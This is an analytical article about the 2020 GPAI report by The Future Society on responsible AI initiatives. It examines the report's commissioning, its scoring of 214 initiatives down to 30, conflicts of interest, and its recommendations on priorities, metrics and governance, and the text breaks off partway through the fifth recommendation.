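# The 2020 GPAI Report "Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem"

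## Who commissioned the report, and what it was meant to do

*Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem* is a December 2020 report on efforts around the world to make artificial intelligence serve the public good. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wrote it for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body then six months old. The report lists 214 initiatives, examines 30 of them more closely, and makes nine recommendations about what GPAI's working group on responsible AI should do next. An initiative could be a guideline, standard, law, software tool, conference or organisation meant to change how people behave with regard to AI. "Responsible AI" means AI developed, used and governed in line with human rights, fairness and the public good.

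### The Global Partnership on AI in 2020

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with fifteen founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Canada and France had pushed for it. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced the plan in 2018 and wanted to model it on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which helped establish a consensus on the climate crisis. The United States stayed out at first because it feared that the group would hamper AI development with rigid standards. It changed its mind in May 2020, when it was more worried about a world shaped by China's view of the technology.

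GPAI was voluntary and built around projects. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the members promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied work. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups had already published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, and the founders wanted tools and projects that would put such principles to use.

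Experts from industry, civil society, government and academia were to carry out GPAI's work in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) shows a council at the top, then a plenary of all the experts, then a steering committee and the four groups. A separate nine-person steering committee, drawn from the responsible AI group, supervised the 2020 report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, hosted GPAI's secretariat in Paris.

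Two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montréal, gave the experts administrative and research support. The Montréal centre, known by its French initials CEIMIA, supported the responsible AI and data governance groups. BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal* reported that the federal government had pledged up to C$10 million over five years and Quebec C$5 million. CEIMIA received the 2020 report, and The Future Society thanked four CEIMIA staff in the acknowledgements.

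### The two standards GPAI borrowed

GPAI took its idea of what good AI would achieve from two existing agreements. One is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. They include good health (goal 3), quality education (goal 4), climate action (goal 13) and peace, justice and strong institutions (goal 16). The UN tracks progress on all 17 goals with 231 indicators.

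The OECD AI Principles come from a Recommendation that the OECD's council adopted in May 2019. There are five of them:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The Future Society scored initiatives against both the OECD AI Principles and the UN Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and relied on the SDGs to decide which problems matter most. The SDGs list problems, nearly all of which would exist without AI. The OECD AI Principles, which more than 40 countries had endorsed by the time GPAI started, mostly concern the conduct of AI systems and of the people who build and run them.

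### The working group

Canada and France invited Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila to co-chair the responsible AI group. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, directed the Mila research institute in Montréal. Chatila was a roboticist at Sorbonne University in Paris. The group's mandate was to foster "the responsible development, use and governance of human-centered AI systems", consistent with the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

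According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the group had 30 members, 14 from technical fields and 16 from the social sciences and humanities, and 40% were women. GPAI's founding members had nominated some, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had recommended others, but all acted in their own right and not as delegates. Of the members, 63% worked in academia, 17% in the private sector (among them Jack Clark of OpenAI and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind), 13% in non-profits and 7% in the public sector. Seven observers also took part, including people from the OECD and UNESCO and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

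The members lived in 17 countries, few of them poor. Argentina had one member, and India and Mexico had two each. No members came from Africa or the Middle East. The co-chairs conceded that the group needed more people from the Global South and a better balance between sectors. The geographic imbalance mattered for the report because The Future Society asked members to suggest initiatives its own search had missed, and people tend to know about projects near them.

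### Why the group wanted a survey first

The members first met, online, on 31 July 2020. At their second meeting, on 25 August, they chose a review of what others were already doing as their first project. They wanted to find gaps that the group could fill in the coming months without repeating national and international work, since avoiding duplication was part of GPAI's purpose. They also wanted to know how people had used AI so far to pursue the SDGs. In their foreword to the 2020 report, the co-chairs also explained that the members had too little time to go through so many initiatives unaided.

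Bengio and Chatila published the call for proposals on the OECD's website in September (*An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*, 2020). The call set three tasks for the contractor.

1. **Catalogue** the main existing initiatives. The call named three kinds to look for: projects and frameworks that put ethical principles into operation or apply AI for social good; ways to detect and reduce bias, discrimination and inequity in AI systems; and tools, certifications and audits for judging whether a system is trustworthy.
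2. **Analyse** the promising ones, meaning those with great potential to contribute to beneficial AI that could also gain from cooperation across borders and sectors.
3. **Recommend** new initiatives, and explain how someone could carry them out in practice.

The weak point in this design is the step from the second task to the third. A catalogue can show where many organisations are already at work and where few are, but not whether a gap is worth filling or whether GPAI is the right body to fill it. To judge that, the authors needed a further standard of importance, and they used the SDGs. Those 17 goals cover most of human welfare, so they exclude very little.

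Bengio and Chatila also presented the survey as groundwork for a longer-term goal. They hoped that by 2022 or 2023 they could help build international mechanisms to coordinate AI projects with a social purpose, bringing together needs, expertise and sources of funding.

### Two months from tender to delivery

The group wanted results for GPAI's first summit in December, which left little time. ORSNZ's *Two Funded Reviews of AI Initiatives* (2020), a notice to members of New Zealand's operations research society, went out on 10 September, so anyone who learned of the tender that way had ten days to write a bid. Nine bidders submitted bids. The dates below come from the record GPAI printed in the working group's report.

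| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 August | Members decide on a review of existing initiatives |
| 20 September | Bidding closes, with nine proposals |
| 28 September | The group's steering committee selects The Future Society after two rounds of evaluation |
| 2 October | The Future Society and the steering committee hold a kick-off meeting |
| 5 October | The Future Society presents its scope and timetable to the whole group |
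| 27 October | The Future Society presents a first draft |
| 4–5 November | Members discuss the draft in three sessions, spread over three time zones |
| 16 November | The Future Society presents a near-final version |
| 23 November | The Future Society submits the report |
| Early December | GPAI holds its first summit, with the report on the programme |

The Future Society had 25 days from the kick-off to the first draft and 52 days from the kick-off to submission. In that time it built the catalogue, scored it twice, studied the shortlist and wrote the recommendations. Over the same weeks it was also working on another report for GPAI, and five of the eight staff it credited on this report are also credited on the other.

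The Future Society lists three meetings with the working group, four with the steering committee, three feedback sessions, seven interviews, a questionnaire sent to the people behind the 30 shortlisted initiatives, and more than 400 comments on shared online documents. The acknowledgements give the number of interviews but don't name the interviewees. This is a lot of consultation for a project of under two months, but much of it was with the client. Apart from the questionnaire and perhaps the interviews, the list includes no step at which people outside GPAI could comment on the draft.

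### Four reports with similar names

GPAI's responsible AI experts and their contractor produced four easily confused reports for the December summit, two on responsible AI and two on the pandemic.

*Areas for Future Action in the Responsible AI Ecosystem* is The Future Society's long report on responsible AI, which contains the catalogue, the 30 case studies and the nine recommendations. It went to CEIMIA in November 2020 and carries the date of the December plenary. The OECD later posted a web page for it, which is listed under The Future Society with the date 2025, the year of the posting.

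The working group's own report is a short document from November 2020. Bengio and Chatila introduced it on behalf of the members, who used The Future Society's recommendations as an input and identified three of the four areas for action as especially pertinent. This report is the source to consult for what the group itself intended to do, since The Future Society had only an advisory role.

The pandemic reports came about in the same way. In the summer of 2020 the responsible AI group formed a subgroup on AI and pandemic response, under Alice Oh of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven. The subgroup's own report, GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), records a separate tender, with a deadline of 29 September and five bids. The Future Society won that tender too, on 5 October, and submitted its pandemic report on the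 same day as its report on responsible AI. The two projects followed much the same plan, but The Future Society's pandemic report has its own catalogue of 93 initiatives, shortlist of 36 and four recommendations.

### How independent the authors were

Bengio and Chatila wrote in the foreword that The Future Society "acted independently from the working group, but consulted its members". Suetens and Oh used nearly the same sentence in their foreword to The Future Society's pandemic report, which suggests it was stock wording more than a considered description.

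The Future Society's staff did the searching, most of the analysis and the drafting. But nine volunteers from the working group, including Chatila, formed the steering committee that chose the contractor, supervised it and gave input on the scoring method. In November the committee met twice to debate which recommendations could go in the final text. The Future Society called the result "a product of collective intelligence" and credited the working group with "input and collaboration".

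The client's influence is clearest in the recommendation to set up small committees on particular themes. Bengio and Chatila raised the possibility of new internal committees on 5 October, three days after the kick-off and three weeks before anyone presented a draft. When the recommendation appeared, The Future Society attributed the choice of the first four themes to the working group. The contractor probably influenced the client too, since GPAI credited the choice to both early discussions and the contractor's preliminary recommendations. Still, the report is poor evidence of what an outsider would have advised on this point.

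The members' involvement in the draft may not matter much for a planning document, since they knew the field and were more likely to act on a draft they had debated. It matters more in crediting the report with GPAI's later decisions, because the group had some of those ideas before the report existed.

Some interests also overlapped. The Future Society was a partner in one of the 30 shortlisted initiatives, which uses AI to analyse company statements on modern slavery, and named itself among the key institutes in another, an annual roundtable on AI governance in Dubai. It disclosed both links in the appendix. Other shortlisted work came from organisations with a member or observer in the group: IBM, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, AI Commons, the OECD and UNESCO. IBM's Francesca Rossi also sat on the steering committee. UNESCO and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation,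 which each had an observer, supported a COVID-19 data alliance that The Future Society created with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to the foundation's *New Global Alliance Takes On Complex COVID-19 Data*.

Some of this was unavoidable, because a survey that excluded every organisation with a seat in the group would have had to omit the OECD's own Recommendation on AI, which GPAI existed partly to promote. There is no evidence in the record that anyone skewed the scores. But when The Future Society described its method, it mentioned no rule for handling its own projects or those of the group's members in the scoring.

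## How 214 initiatives were surveyed and cut to 30

### Building the catalogue

The Future Society took its first entries from three published inventories: Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey of AI ethics guidelines (2019), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It added entries from the working group's background material and its own earlier maps of the field, then searched for initiatives in countries that were still badly underrepresented. Finally, it asked the group's members what was missing.

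The staff gave each initiative a row in a spreadsheet and filled it in from news coverage, official websites and published literature. The columns covered the organisation behind the initiative, its sector, target audience, stage of development, start date, country of origin and geographical scope, a link and a short description.

The broad definition of an initiative came from research on institutions, much of it by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. It allowed a wide search, but the resulting list had very unequal entries. They include a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, and a committee of the International Organization for Standardization that had published six AI standards and was working on 21 more. The AI for SDGs Think Tank, run from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts as one entry, although it is a repository of more than 215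 applied projects.

The Future Society sorted the entries into three categories, with a test question for each.

- **AI and ethics** (120 initiatives): does it describe the future we should want? One example is the Council of Europe's charter on the use of AI in courts.
- **AI and governance** (117): does it show how to get there? This category holds standards, audits, certifications and risk assessments, such as Japan's guidelines for managing the quality of machine learning products.
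- **AI and social good** (52): does it put such guidance into practice, with the explicit aim of advancing the SDGs? Open Kinyarwanda, a public collection of recorded speech in Rwanda's official language, is in this group.

These figures add up to 289 because an initiative could belong to more than one category. The overlap is mostly between ethics and governance. The Future Society counted 179 initiatives in at least one of the two, so 58 were in both, about half of each category.

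The sizes of the categories partly reflect where the search began. All three starting inventories were collections of principles or guidelines, which favoured the ethics category. None was a collection of applied projects, although the Beijing repository alone held about four times as many applied projects as the catalogue. The catalogue's two-to-one ratio of ethical frameworks to applied projects is therefore not a reliable estimate of the worldwide ratio.

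### What the catalogue showed

On 11 November 2020 the catalogue covered 189 organisations or authors from 38 countries and regions. Over 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, and three (1.4%) came from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China accounted for 19 initiatives, of which 14 were social good projects and five were among the 179 initiatives on ethics or governance. The Future Society thought this could hinder the adoption of responsible AI in those economies.

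The imbalance is probably real, but the catalogue is a poor measure of its size. The Future Society conceded that the backgrounds of its staff and of the group's members had probably affected which regions were underrepresented. The team could read Chinese, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Japanese and Spanish, and it acknowledged significant gaps for African, Arabic, Central and Eastern European, and South-East Asian initiatives. A project in Mozambique with a website only in Portuguese was unlikely to be found. The 1.4% figure therefore reflects both how few initiatives Africa had and how hard they were for this team to find, and the two effects can't be separated using the catalogue.

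The team also had only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began.

The initiatives started between April 2011 and September 2020. On average, ethics initiatives began in April 2018, governance initiatives in November 2018 and social good initiatives in February 2019. The Future Society interpreted this as a shift in the field from principles to practice to applied projects.

That may be right, but the earliest and latest averages are ten months apart, and the method could have produced much of that gap. The starting inventories dated from 2019 and early 2020, so they could contain only ethics documents that were public by then, while the staff looked for other kinds of initiative in autumn 2020. Applied projects also tend to vanish from the web when their funding ends, but principles stay up for years, so a search in 2020 would find old principles more easily than old projects.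 Half of the ethics initiatives are also governance initiatives, so the two averages are partly calculated from the same initiatives.

### What became of the catalogue

The Future Society called the catalogue "living" and hoped it would grow through crowdsourcing. It kept the list in a Google spreadsheet, and the report gives only the link. GPAI's *Responsible AI*, a page of the working group's publications, lists the 2020 report but not the catalogue. It is uncertain whether the spreadsheet still exists. Without it, nobody can recalculate the regional percentages, because the report describes only the 30 shortlisted initiatives in detail.

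Larger lists of initiatives are now available. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, describes a database of 734 initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024, and uses it to examine whether AI policy is gaining traction in the Global South. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2026) covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National officials can add entries and OECD analysts update them, which is more dependable than relying on a contractor's spreadsheet. GPAI has its own entry, last updated in May 2026.

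*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, has a shorter list that the agency calls non-exhaustive. It includes several African initiatives that began after the 2020 survey, such as the African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024. All three sources deal mainly with policy, so none replaces the catalogue's record of applied projects.

### How the scoring worked

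The Future Society wanted a varied sample of promising initiatives. Its scoring, adapted from a World Bank guide to evaluating development aid, used 23 indicators grouped under four criteria.

- **Potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives** (five indicators), such as geographical scope, target audience and collaboration across sectors and regions.
- **Diversity and inclusiveness** (seven), such as country of origin, the make-up of the core team, and ease of access for people with slow internet connections.
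- **Effectiveness and alignment with the SDGs and the OECD AI Principles** (five), such as clear objectives, success in meeting them and the number of SDGs served.
- **Maturity and potential for adoption** (six), such as stage of development, current use, budget and scalability.

Each criterion was scored from 0 to 5. The first round used two of the criteria and only some of their indicators, and the second used all the criteria and indicators.

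| Step | Basis | Rule for staying in | Initiatives left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | Potential to contribute; diversity | At least 7 out of 10 | 64 |
| Second cut | All four criteria | Above 15 out of 20 | 35 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Similarity to a higher-scoring initiative | Not too similar | 30 |

In the last step, the team went down the list from the highest score and used its judgement to drop any initiative too similar to one above it in country, sector, category or organisation. The report does not name the five initiatives dropped. The team kept two from the IEEE Standards Association, the standards body of a large engineers' organisation.

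The Future Society wrote that it scored all 214 initiatives, but its footnote to that passage gives the number as 207, the total on 22 October. If the footnote is right, the seven initiatives added later could not have reached the shortlist. The 64 initiatives that survived the first cut are 30% of 214 or 31% of 207, so the percentage barely changes. The first draft followed only five days after 22 October. The Future Society did the scoring and the analysis in parallel and drew its first ideas for future action from the 64, so the exact membership of the final 30 mattered less to the advice than the order of the report suggests.

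### What the first cut could miss

The first round used the two criteria that were easiest to judge from the spreadsheet. This was a sensible way to save time, but it eliminated about 150 initiatives before anyone had scored them for effectiveness or maturity.

Suppose a company has built a tool for detecting bias in recruitment software. The tool works well, and many employers in its home country use it. It scores 4 for its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives but only 2.5 for diversity and inclusiveness, because the whole team has the same background and the tool exists in one language. The total is 6.5 out of 10, so the tool fails the first cut. If it had gone through and then scored 5 each for effectiveness and maturity, it would have had 16.5 out of 20 and passed the second cut.

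The second cut could also wrongly keep an initiative, because no criterion had its own minimum score. An initiative that scored 5 on three criteria and 0.5 on effectiveness would have passed with a total of 15.5.

The Future Society reported one statistical check, a correlation of 0.36 between the scores from the two rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The Future Society took the result as grounds for confidence in the first scores and as a sign that the extra research had been useful.

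A correlation of 0.36 is weak support, because it means that one set of scores accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation is automatic, since the two first-round criteria make up half of the second total. However, only initiatives that passed the first cut had both scores, and leaving out low scorers usually makes a correlation smaller. The check also doesn't show how many good initiatives the first cut rejected, which is the main worry. The team could have measured this by scoring a few dozen of the rejected initiatives on all four criteria and counting how many would have passed.

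### The 30 that were left

Eleven of the shortlisted initiatives are cross-regional. Asia has five, Europe four, Latin America and North America three each, and Africa and Oceania two each. Twelve of the 30 (40%) are in the social good category, compared with 24% of the catalogue. Africa's share rose from 1.4% of the catalogue to about 7% of the shortlist. The scoring favoured this outcome because diversity counted in both rounds and country of origin was one of the diversity indicators. Percentages calculated from the shortlist therefore do not describe responsible AI initiatives in general.

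The classification is slightly inconsistent. The Future Society counted one private-sector initiative in its summary table but labelled two as private-sector in the case studies. It listed UNICEF's project on AI and children under ethics in one place and under governance in another.

The initiatives differed widely in scale and in what they had achieved. Elements of AI, a set of free online courses from the University of Helsinki and the consultancy Reaktor, had more than 545,000 sign-ups from over 170 countries. In New Zealand, 26 agencies had signed the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand, a short list of commitments on how government uses algorithms. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, had been signed by 1,677 AI and robotics researchers and endorsed by the state government.

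By contrast, the entry for a pilot project in the Mexican state of Jalisco is one of the few that compare a stated goal with a measured result. The project uses AI to screen photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Its developers wanted the system to catch at least 80% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy patients. So far their models had caught 80–89% and cleared 85–92%, meeting the first target but missing the second.

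The Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain for Healthcare Initiative in Africa had far less evidence of results. It belongs to Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company based in Hong Kong. Under effectiveness, The Future Society reported the company's suggestion that its AI could halve the cost of medical treatment within a couple of years, but gave no results from Africa. The initiative must still have scored above 15 out of 20 to be on the list.

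### Promise more than results

The indicators help explain how that could happen. The Future Society divided the 23 indicators into the four stages that aid evaluators use. Fifteen cover the first two stages, with eight on inputs, such as budget and staff, and seven on activities, or what an initiative does with those inputs. Six cover outputs, the immediate products, and two cover outcomes, the changes in the world that follow.

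The two outcome indicators are the initiative's category and its *potential* to benefit marginalised groups or countries in the Global South, so neither measures an outcome.

The Future Society explained that most initiatives were still being implemented and had not yet had outcomes, and that even in development aid it is hard to credit a change to one project. This is a fair defence for a prototype launched in June 2020, but it is less convincing for the Asilomar principles, which had been public for nearly four years. The shortlist is best read as a list of initiatives that looked well designed and capable of spreading, rather than ones that had worked.

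Of the 30 initiatives, 25 answered the questionnaire. In the case studies, The Future Society combined their answers with its own research without marking which was which. The entry on the IEEE's ethics initiative describes the IEEE as the first "organization of our size" to call for ethical decisions at the start of design, a phrase that someone at the IEEE presumably wrote. The entry on the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles drafted with the public's help, describes them as "perfectly aligned" with the OECD's principles. Readers can rely on these entries for what an initiative is and who runs it, but the praise may be the initiative's own.

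### Ties between the judges and the judged

At least eight of the 30 initiatives were linked to The Future Society or to a member of the working group. The table compares the organisations named in the case studies with the affiliations published by GPAI and by Bengio and Chatila.

| Shortlisted initiative | Organisation named | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery (AIMS) | Walk Free, The Future Society and two others | The contractor was a partner |
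| Global Governance of AI Roundtable | World Government Summit | The contractor helped to organise it |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | Francesca Rossi, steering committee |
| Montréal Declaration | Université de Montréal | Yoshua Bengio, co-chair; Catherine Régis, steering committee |
| CDEI Review of Online Targeting | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Roger Taylor, member |
| AI Commons | AI Commons | Amir Banifatemi, observer |
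| OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD | Karine Perset, observer |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Cédric Wachholz, observer |

Eight is a minimum, because the comparison covers only the affiliations in those lists, not other committees or projects members had worked on.

The Future Society was more open about one of its own ties than the other. The AIMS entry lists it by its full name as a responsible organisation, but the roundtable entry gives only the initials "TFS", at the end of a list that includes the OECD and UNESCO. The roundtable entry also mentions a team of four who co-produced the event, but doesn't say who they worked for.

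The Future Society had described a bigger role for itself two years earlier. In the Internet Governance Forum workshop proposal *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI* (2018), it wrote that it "led the organisation of the first roundtable". Its press release, *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), described a smaller role, an invitation to contribute to the organisation and deliberations. The release quoted Nicolas Miailhe, then The Future Society's president and later research director for the 2020 report. By either account, The Future Society had helped to set up the roundtable it was assessing, and the case study does not disclose this.

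The ties between the shortlist and the working group's members are harder to interpret, because the criteria rewarded large international projects, so even impartial scorers would have picked some from the members' own organisations. The Future Society did not print the individual scores or the number of similar ties among the initiatives that were not shortlisted, and both are needed to test for favouritism.

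The Future Society described some safeguards. It applied the same criteria to every initiative, and the steering committee commented on the method at set points during the work. These steps guard against arbitrary scoring but not against a conflict of interest, particularly as Rossi and Régis sat on that committee. The Future Society stated no rule on such conflicts and mentioned no second scorer. The stakes were modest, since a place on the shortlist brought attention and not money. But precautions would have taken little effort. Someone outside The Future Society could have scored AIMS and the roundtable, and each of the eight case studies could have disclosed the connection in a line.

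## The gaps the report found and the nine things it recommended

After the scoring, The Future Society compared the shortlisted initiatives to see what had helped them and what had held them back. It found four gaps, turned each into an "area for future action", and made two or three recommendations per area. It addressed all nine recommendations to GPAI and its working group, not to the initiatives.

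| Gap | Recommendations | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is spread over too many problems | 1. Set up a process for choosing priorities<br>2. Create committees on four themes | No count; two exceptions named |
| Initiatives lack metrics and a stated path to impact | 3. Agree a taxonomy and a measurement system<br>4. Build an impact assessment method | No count; mixed examples in the case studies |
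| Initiatives overlap, and governments lack capacity | 5. Create a committee on governance<br>6. Coordinate initiatives<br>7. Train policymakers | No count; a few examples |
| The Global South and marginalised groups are underrepresented | 8. Spread good inclusion practices<br>9. Work with bodies that gather representative input | Counts for regions, none for marginalised groups |

The regional imbalance is the best-supported gap, because The Future Society could count countries of origin in its catalogue. Elsewhere it wrote "most", "many" or "numerous" and gave no figures.

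### Choosing what to work on

People can apply AI to so many problems that those working on responsible AI have trouble choosing among them. The Future Society wrote that most initiatives were too broad and failed to target the most important issues. It named two exceptions, the British review of online targeting and UNICEF's project on AI and children, but didn't say how many initiatives it judged too broad or what criteria it used.

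The case studies allow a rough check. They credit at least 13 of the 30 initiatives with serving six or more of the 17 SDGs, or the whole set. They credit the IEEE's ethics initiative with ten goals and the review of online targeting with two, and they say the Asilomar principles affect poverty and hunger. Many of the initiatives were therefore broad, although 13 out of 30 is not "most" and counting goals is a crude test. The Future Society criticised this breadth, but its sample probably favoured broad initiatives because the number of SDGs served was one of its scoring indicators.

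Its first recommendation was a regular process for choosing priorities, perhaps once a year, in which the working group's members would judge possible themes on four factors:

- **Impact:** is there a strong global need, for example because the market has failed?
- **Urgency:** is there a window of opportunity, and would delay be costly?
- **Feasibility:** can AI help in a way that is cost-effective and safe?
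- **Relevance:** is GPAI, as an international body, well placed to act?

Members could draw on expert surveys, workshops or the SDG indicators, and would watch for early signs of trouble, such as poor preparation for a pandemic. GPAI would then take the chosen priorities to governments, funders and companies. The Future Society set no weights or pass marks for the factors.

It also recommended starting work at once on four themes that the working group had picked. A committee focused on each theme would review the evidence, list the main uncertainties and give governments advice that reflected the scientific consensus.

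| Committee | SDGs | Proposed work | Initiative to build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and Transparency of Social Media | 16 | Set limits on profile targeting; support research on tools such as fake-news detectors and on the platforms' own algorithms; press companies for more transparency | British review of online targeting |
| AI and Education | 4 | Plan joint projects to support teachers and improve learning; promote AI literacy; study what would work in lower-income countries | Elements of AI |
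| Drug Discovery and Open Science | 3 | Help AI serve public health ahead of profit; find licensing rules that put key drugs within reach of lower-income countries | Insilico Medicine's initiative in Africa |
| Climate Change and Biodiversity | 13, 14, 15 | Use AI to fight climate change; reduce AI's own environmental impact; help to halt the loss of species | iGamma, a Mexican system for assessing ecosystems |

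The Future Society wrote that the four themes had been "considered relevant" under the four factors, but it published no scores for them or for any theme the group had rejected, so readers can't tell why education made the list and, for example, clean water did not. The remits also vary in focus. The social media committee had specific subjects to study, such as recommender systems and political advertising, while the education committee's remit ranged from school management to lifelong learning.

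### Antibiotics as a test of the four factors

The Future Society called antibiotics a particularly pressing case for the drug discovery committee, and gave enough of its reasoning for a reader to apply the factors to this case.

On impact, it argued that antibiotics are too unprofitable for companies to develop, and that this market failure would lead to more than 10 million deaths a year by 2050. That figure, now outdated, comes from the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Review's projection drew scientific criticism, and forecasts 1.91 million deaths attributable to bacterial resistance in 2050. These are deaths that would not occur if the drugs still worked. A wider measure, which counts every death that would not occur without the resistant infection, gives 8.22 million.

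In November 2026, the World Health Organization (WHO) was still warning that antimicrobial resistance (AMR) could cause up to 39 million deaths in total by 2050, according to Shetty (2026), *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*. Models may underestimate the deaths in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had estimated.

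Antibiotics therefore pass the impact test even with the lower forecast. But Naghavi and colleagues also estimated how many deaths different remedies could prevent between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, could prevent 11.1 million deaths. Better treatment of severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million. The two totals may not count exactly the same kinds of death, but the large difference suggests that the committee's work on licensing for lower-income countries could matter more than its work on discovery.

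Delay would also do serious harm. According to Shetty, Jean Pierre Nyemazi of the WHO told reporters that new treatments are not keeping pace with resistance. It is less clear that there was a window of opportunity, since resistance is a slow, steady problem and The Future Society gave no reason for acting in 2021 in particular.

Feasibility has the least support. The test requires successful uses of AI or, failing that, promising theory, and The Future Society cited neither for antibiotics. It suggested building on Insilico's initiative, which had no results from Africa. There is slightly more evidence now, though it comes from one patient and concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria, rather than antibiotics. Radical Numerics (2026), an AI company, announced in October 2026 that a patient had received phages designed by its model. The patient had a resistant *E. coli* infection, and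 the company has not said whether the treatment helped, according to EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026). Even if AI reduced the cost of finding antibiotics, selling them would be no more profitable.

On relevance, the case for international cooperation is strong because resistant bacteria cross borders and licensing rules involve many governments. The case for GPAI in particular is weaker because its members mostly knew about AI and ethics. The Future Society said the committee would have to consult closely with infectious disease specialists.

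Antibiotics do fairly well on three of the four factors and poorly on the other. But tuberculosis or crop disease might do as well, and the framework gives no way to rank them. The four factors are useful for rejecting bad ideas, but choosing among good ones would require scores or an explicit comparison, which The Future Society did not provide.

### Measuring whether initiatives work

The Future Society found that many initiatives had no clear, public impact pathway, which is an account of how an initiative's activities should lead to the change it wants. Most also lacked metrics. It suggested two reasons. Ethics and governance initiatives tend to be far from practical results, and many initiatives have no direct contact with national or local authorities, so their work never enters the official statistics on the SDGs.

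The case studies varied in how well they measured their results. The project on modern slavery listed a 90% cut in the time needed to assess a company's statement, and 90% accuracy compared with the prototype's 68%. Elements of AI set out to train 1% of Finland's population and later raised the target to 1% of the world's. IBM reported that its toolkit for explaining AI models had 697 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measures interest more than benefit. The Future Society found no performance metrics for the AI for SDGs Think Tank, and couldn't tell whether anyone had put UNICEF's guidance into practice.

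The report could have published a count of how many initiatives had clear metrics, since this was one of the indicators used to score each of the 64 initiatives in the second round. The gap is still probably real. The scoring favoured initiatives with clear metrics, so if some on the shortlist had none, the rest of the catalogue was unlikely to be better.

The third recommendation was an agreement among GPAI governments on what responsible AI means and how to measure it. The Future Society proposed measures at three levels.

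- **The system**, before anyone deploys it. Measures could cover fairness, explainability, energy use, and the size and variety of the training data. They could also cover whether the system behaves as expected and avoids "corner solutions", extreme ways of meeting a target that its designers did not want.
- **The deployed application.** Measures could include how far humans intervene, how many people the decisions affect, and what a failure would cost.
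- **The effect on society.** Here The Future Society pointed to the UN's SDG indicators.

At the system level, for example, the developers of the Mexican retina-screening pilot can measure the percentage of cases it catches. Once hospitals use it, they can count the patients screened and the times a doctor overrules it. The effect on society would be fewer people going blind, which is much harder to measure. The SDG indicators describe whole countries, so a pilot in three hospitals would hardly change them, and any change would have other causes too. The indicators are better suited to governments than to individual projects.

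The Future Society also hoped that system-level metrics would create financial incentives for organisations to contribute to the public good. Those incentives would give organisations some reason to act on the metrics, but also a reason to improve their scores without improving their systems.

The fourth recommendation was a method for assessing impact, using the agreed definitions. It would cover whether a system is compatible with society's values and whether its use advances the SDGs or other social goals. Assessing both is sensible because a system can meet one standard and fail the other, for example by doing good while treating some people unfairly. The Future Society suggested building on the AI Now Institute's framework, which helps public bodies decide whether an algorithmic system is appropriate. It left the questions and the scoring to the working group, which was to hold an online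 workshop and choose someone to write a first draft.

### Overlapping initiatives and unprepared governments

The Future Society wrote that many initiatives in the catalogue had overlapping aims. Its clearest example is standards, where the IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization and a Chinese government institute were sometimes working on the same aspects of responsible AI. It accepted that some overlap is healthy, since competing initiatives may develop better practices. But outsiders such as regulators, trade unions and local authorities then have to work out which guidance to follow.

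The report's evidence on governments was narrower. The Inter-American Development Bank's initiative reported a lack of technical capacity, especially in the public sector, as a main obstacle in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Future Society's published method includes no survey of governments, so the extent of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

The fifth recommendation was to create a committee on governance issues and means that would work across the four themes. It would review and improve tools such as risk assessments, audit procedures and model company policies, and promote them to governments. When a system caused harm, the committee's practices should make it possible to find out who was accountable and whether the cause was bad luck, negligence or malice.

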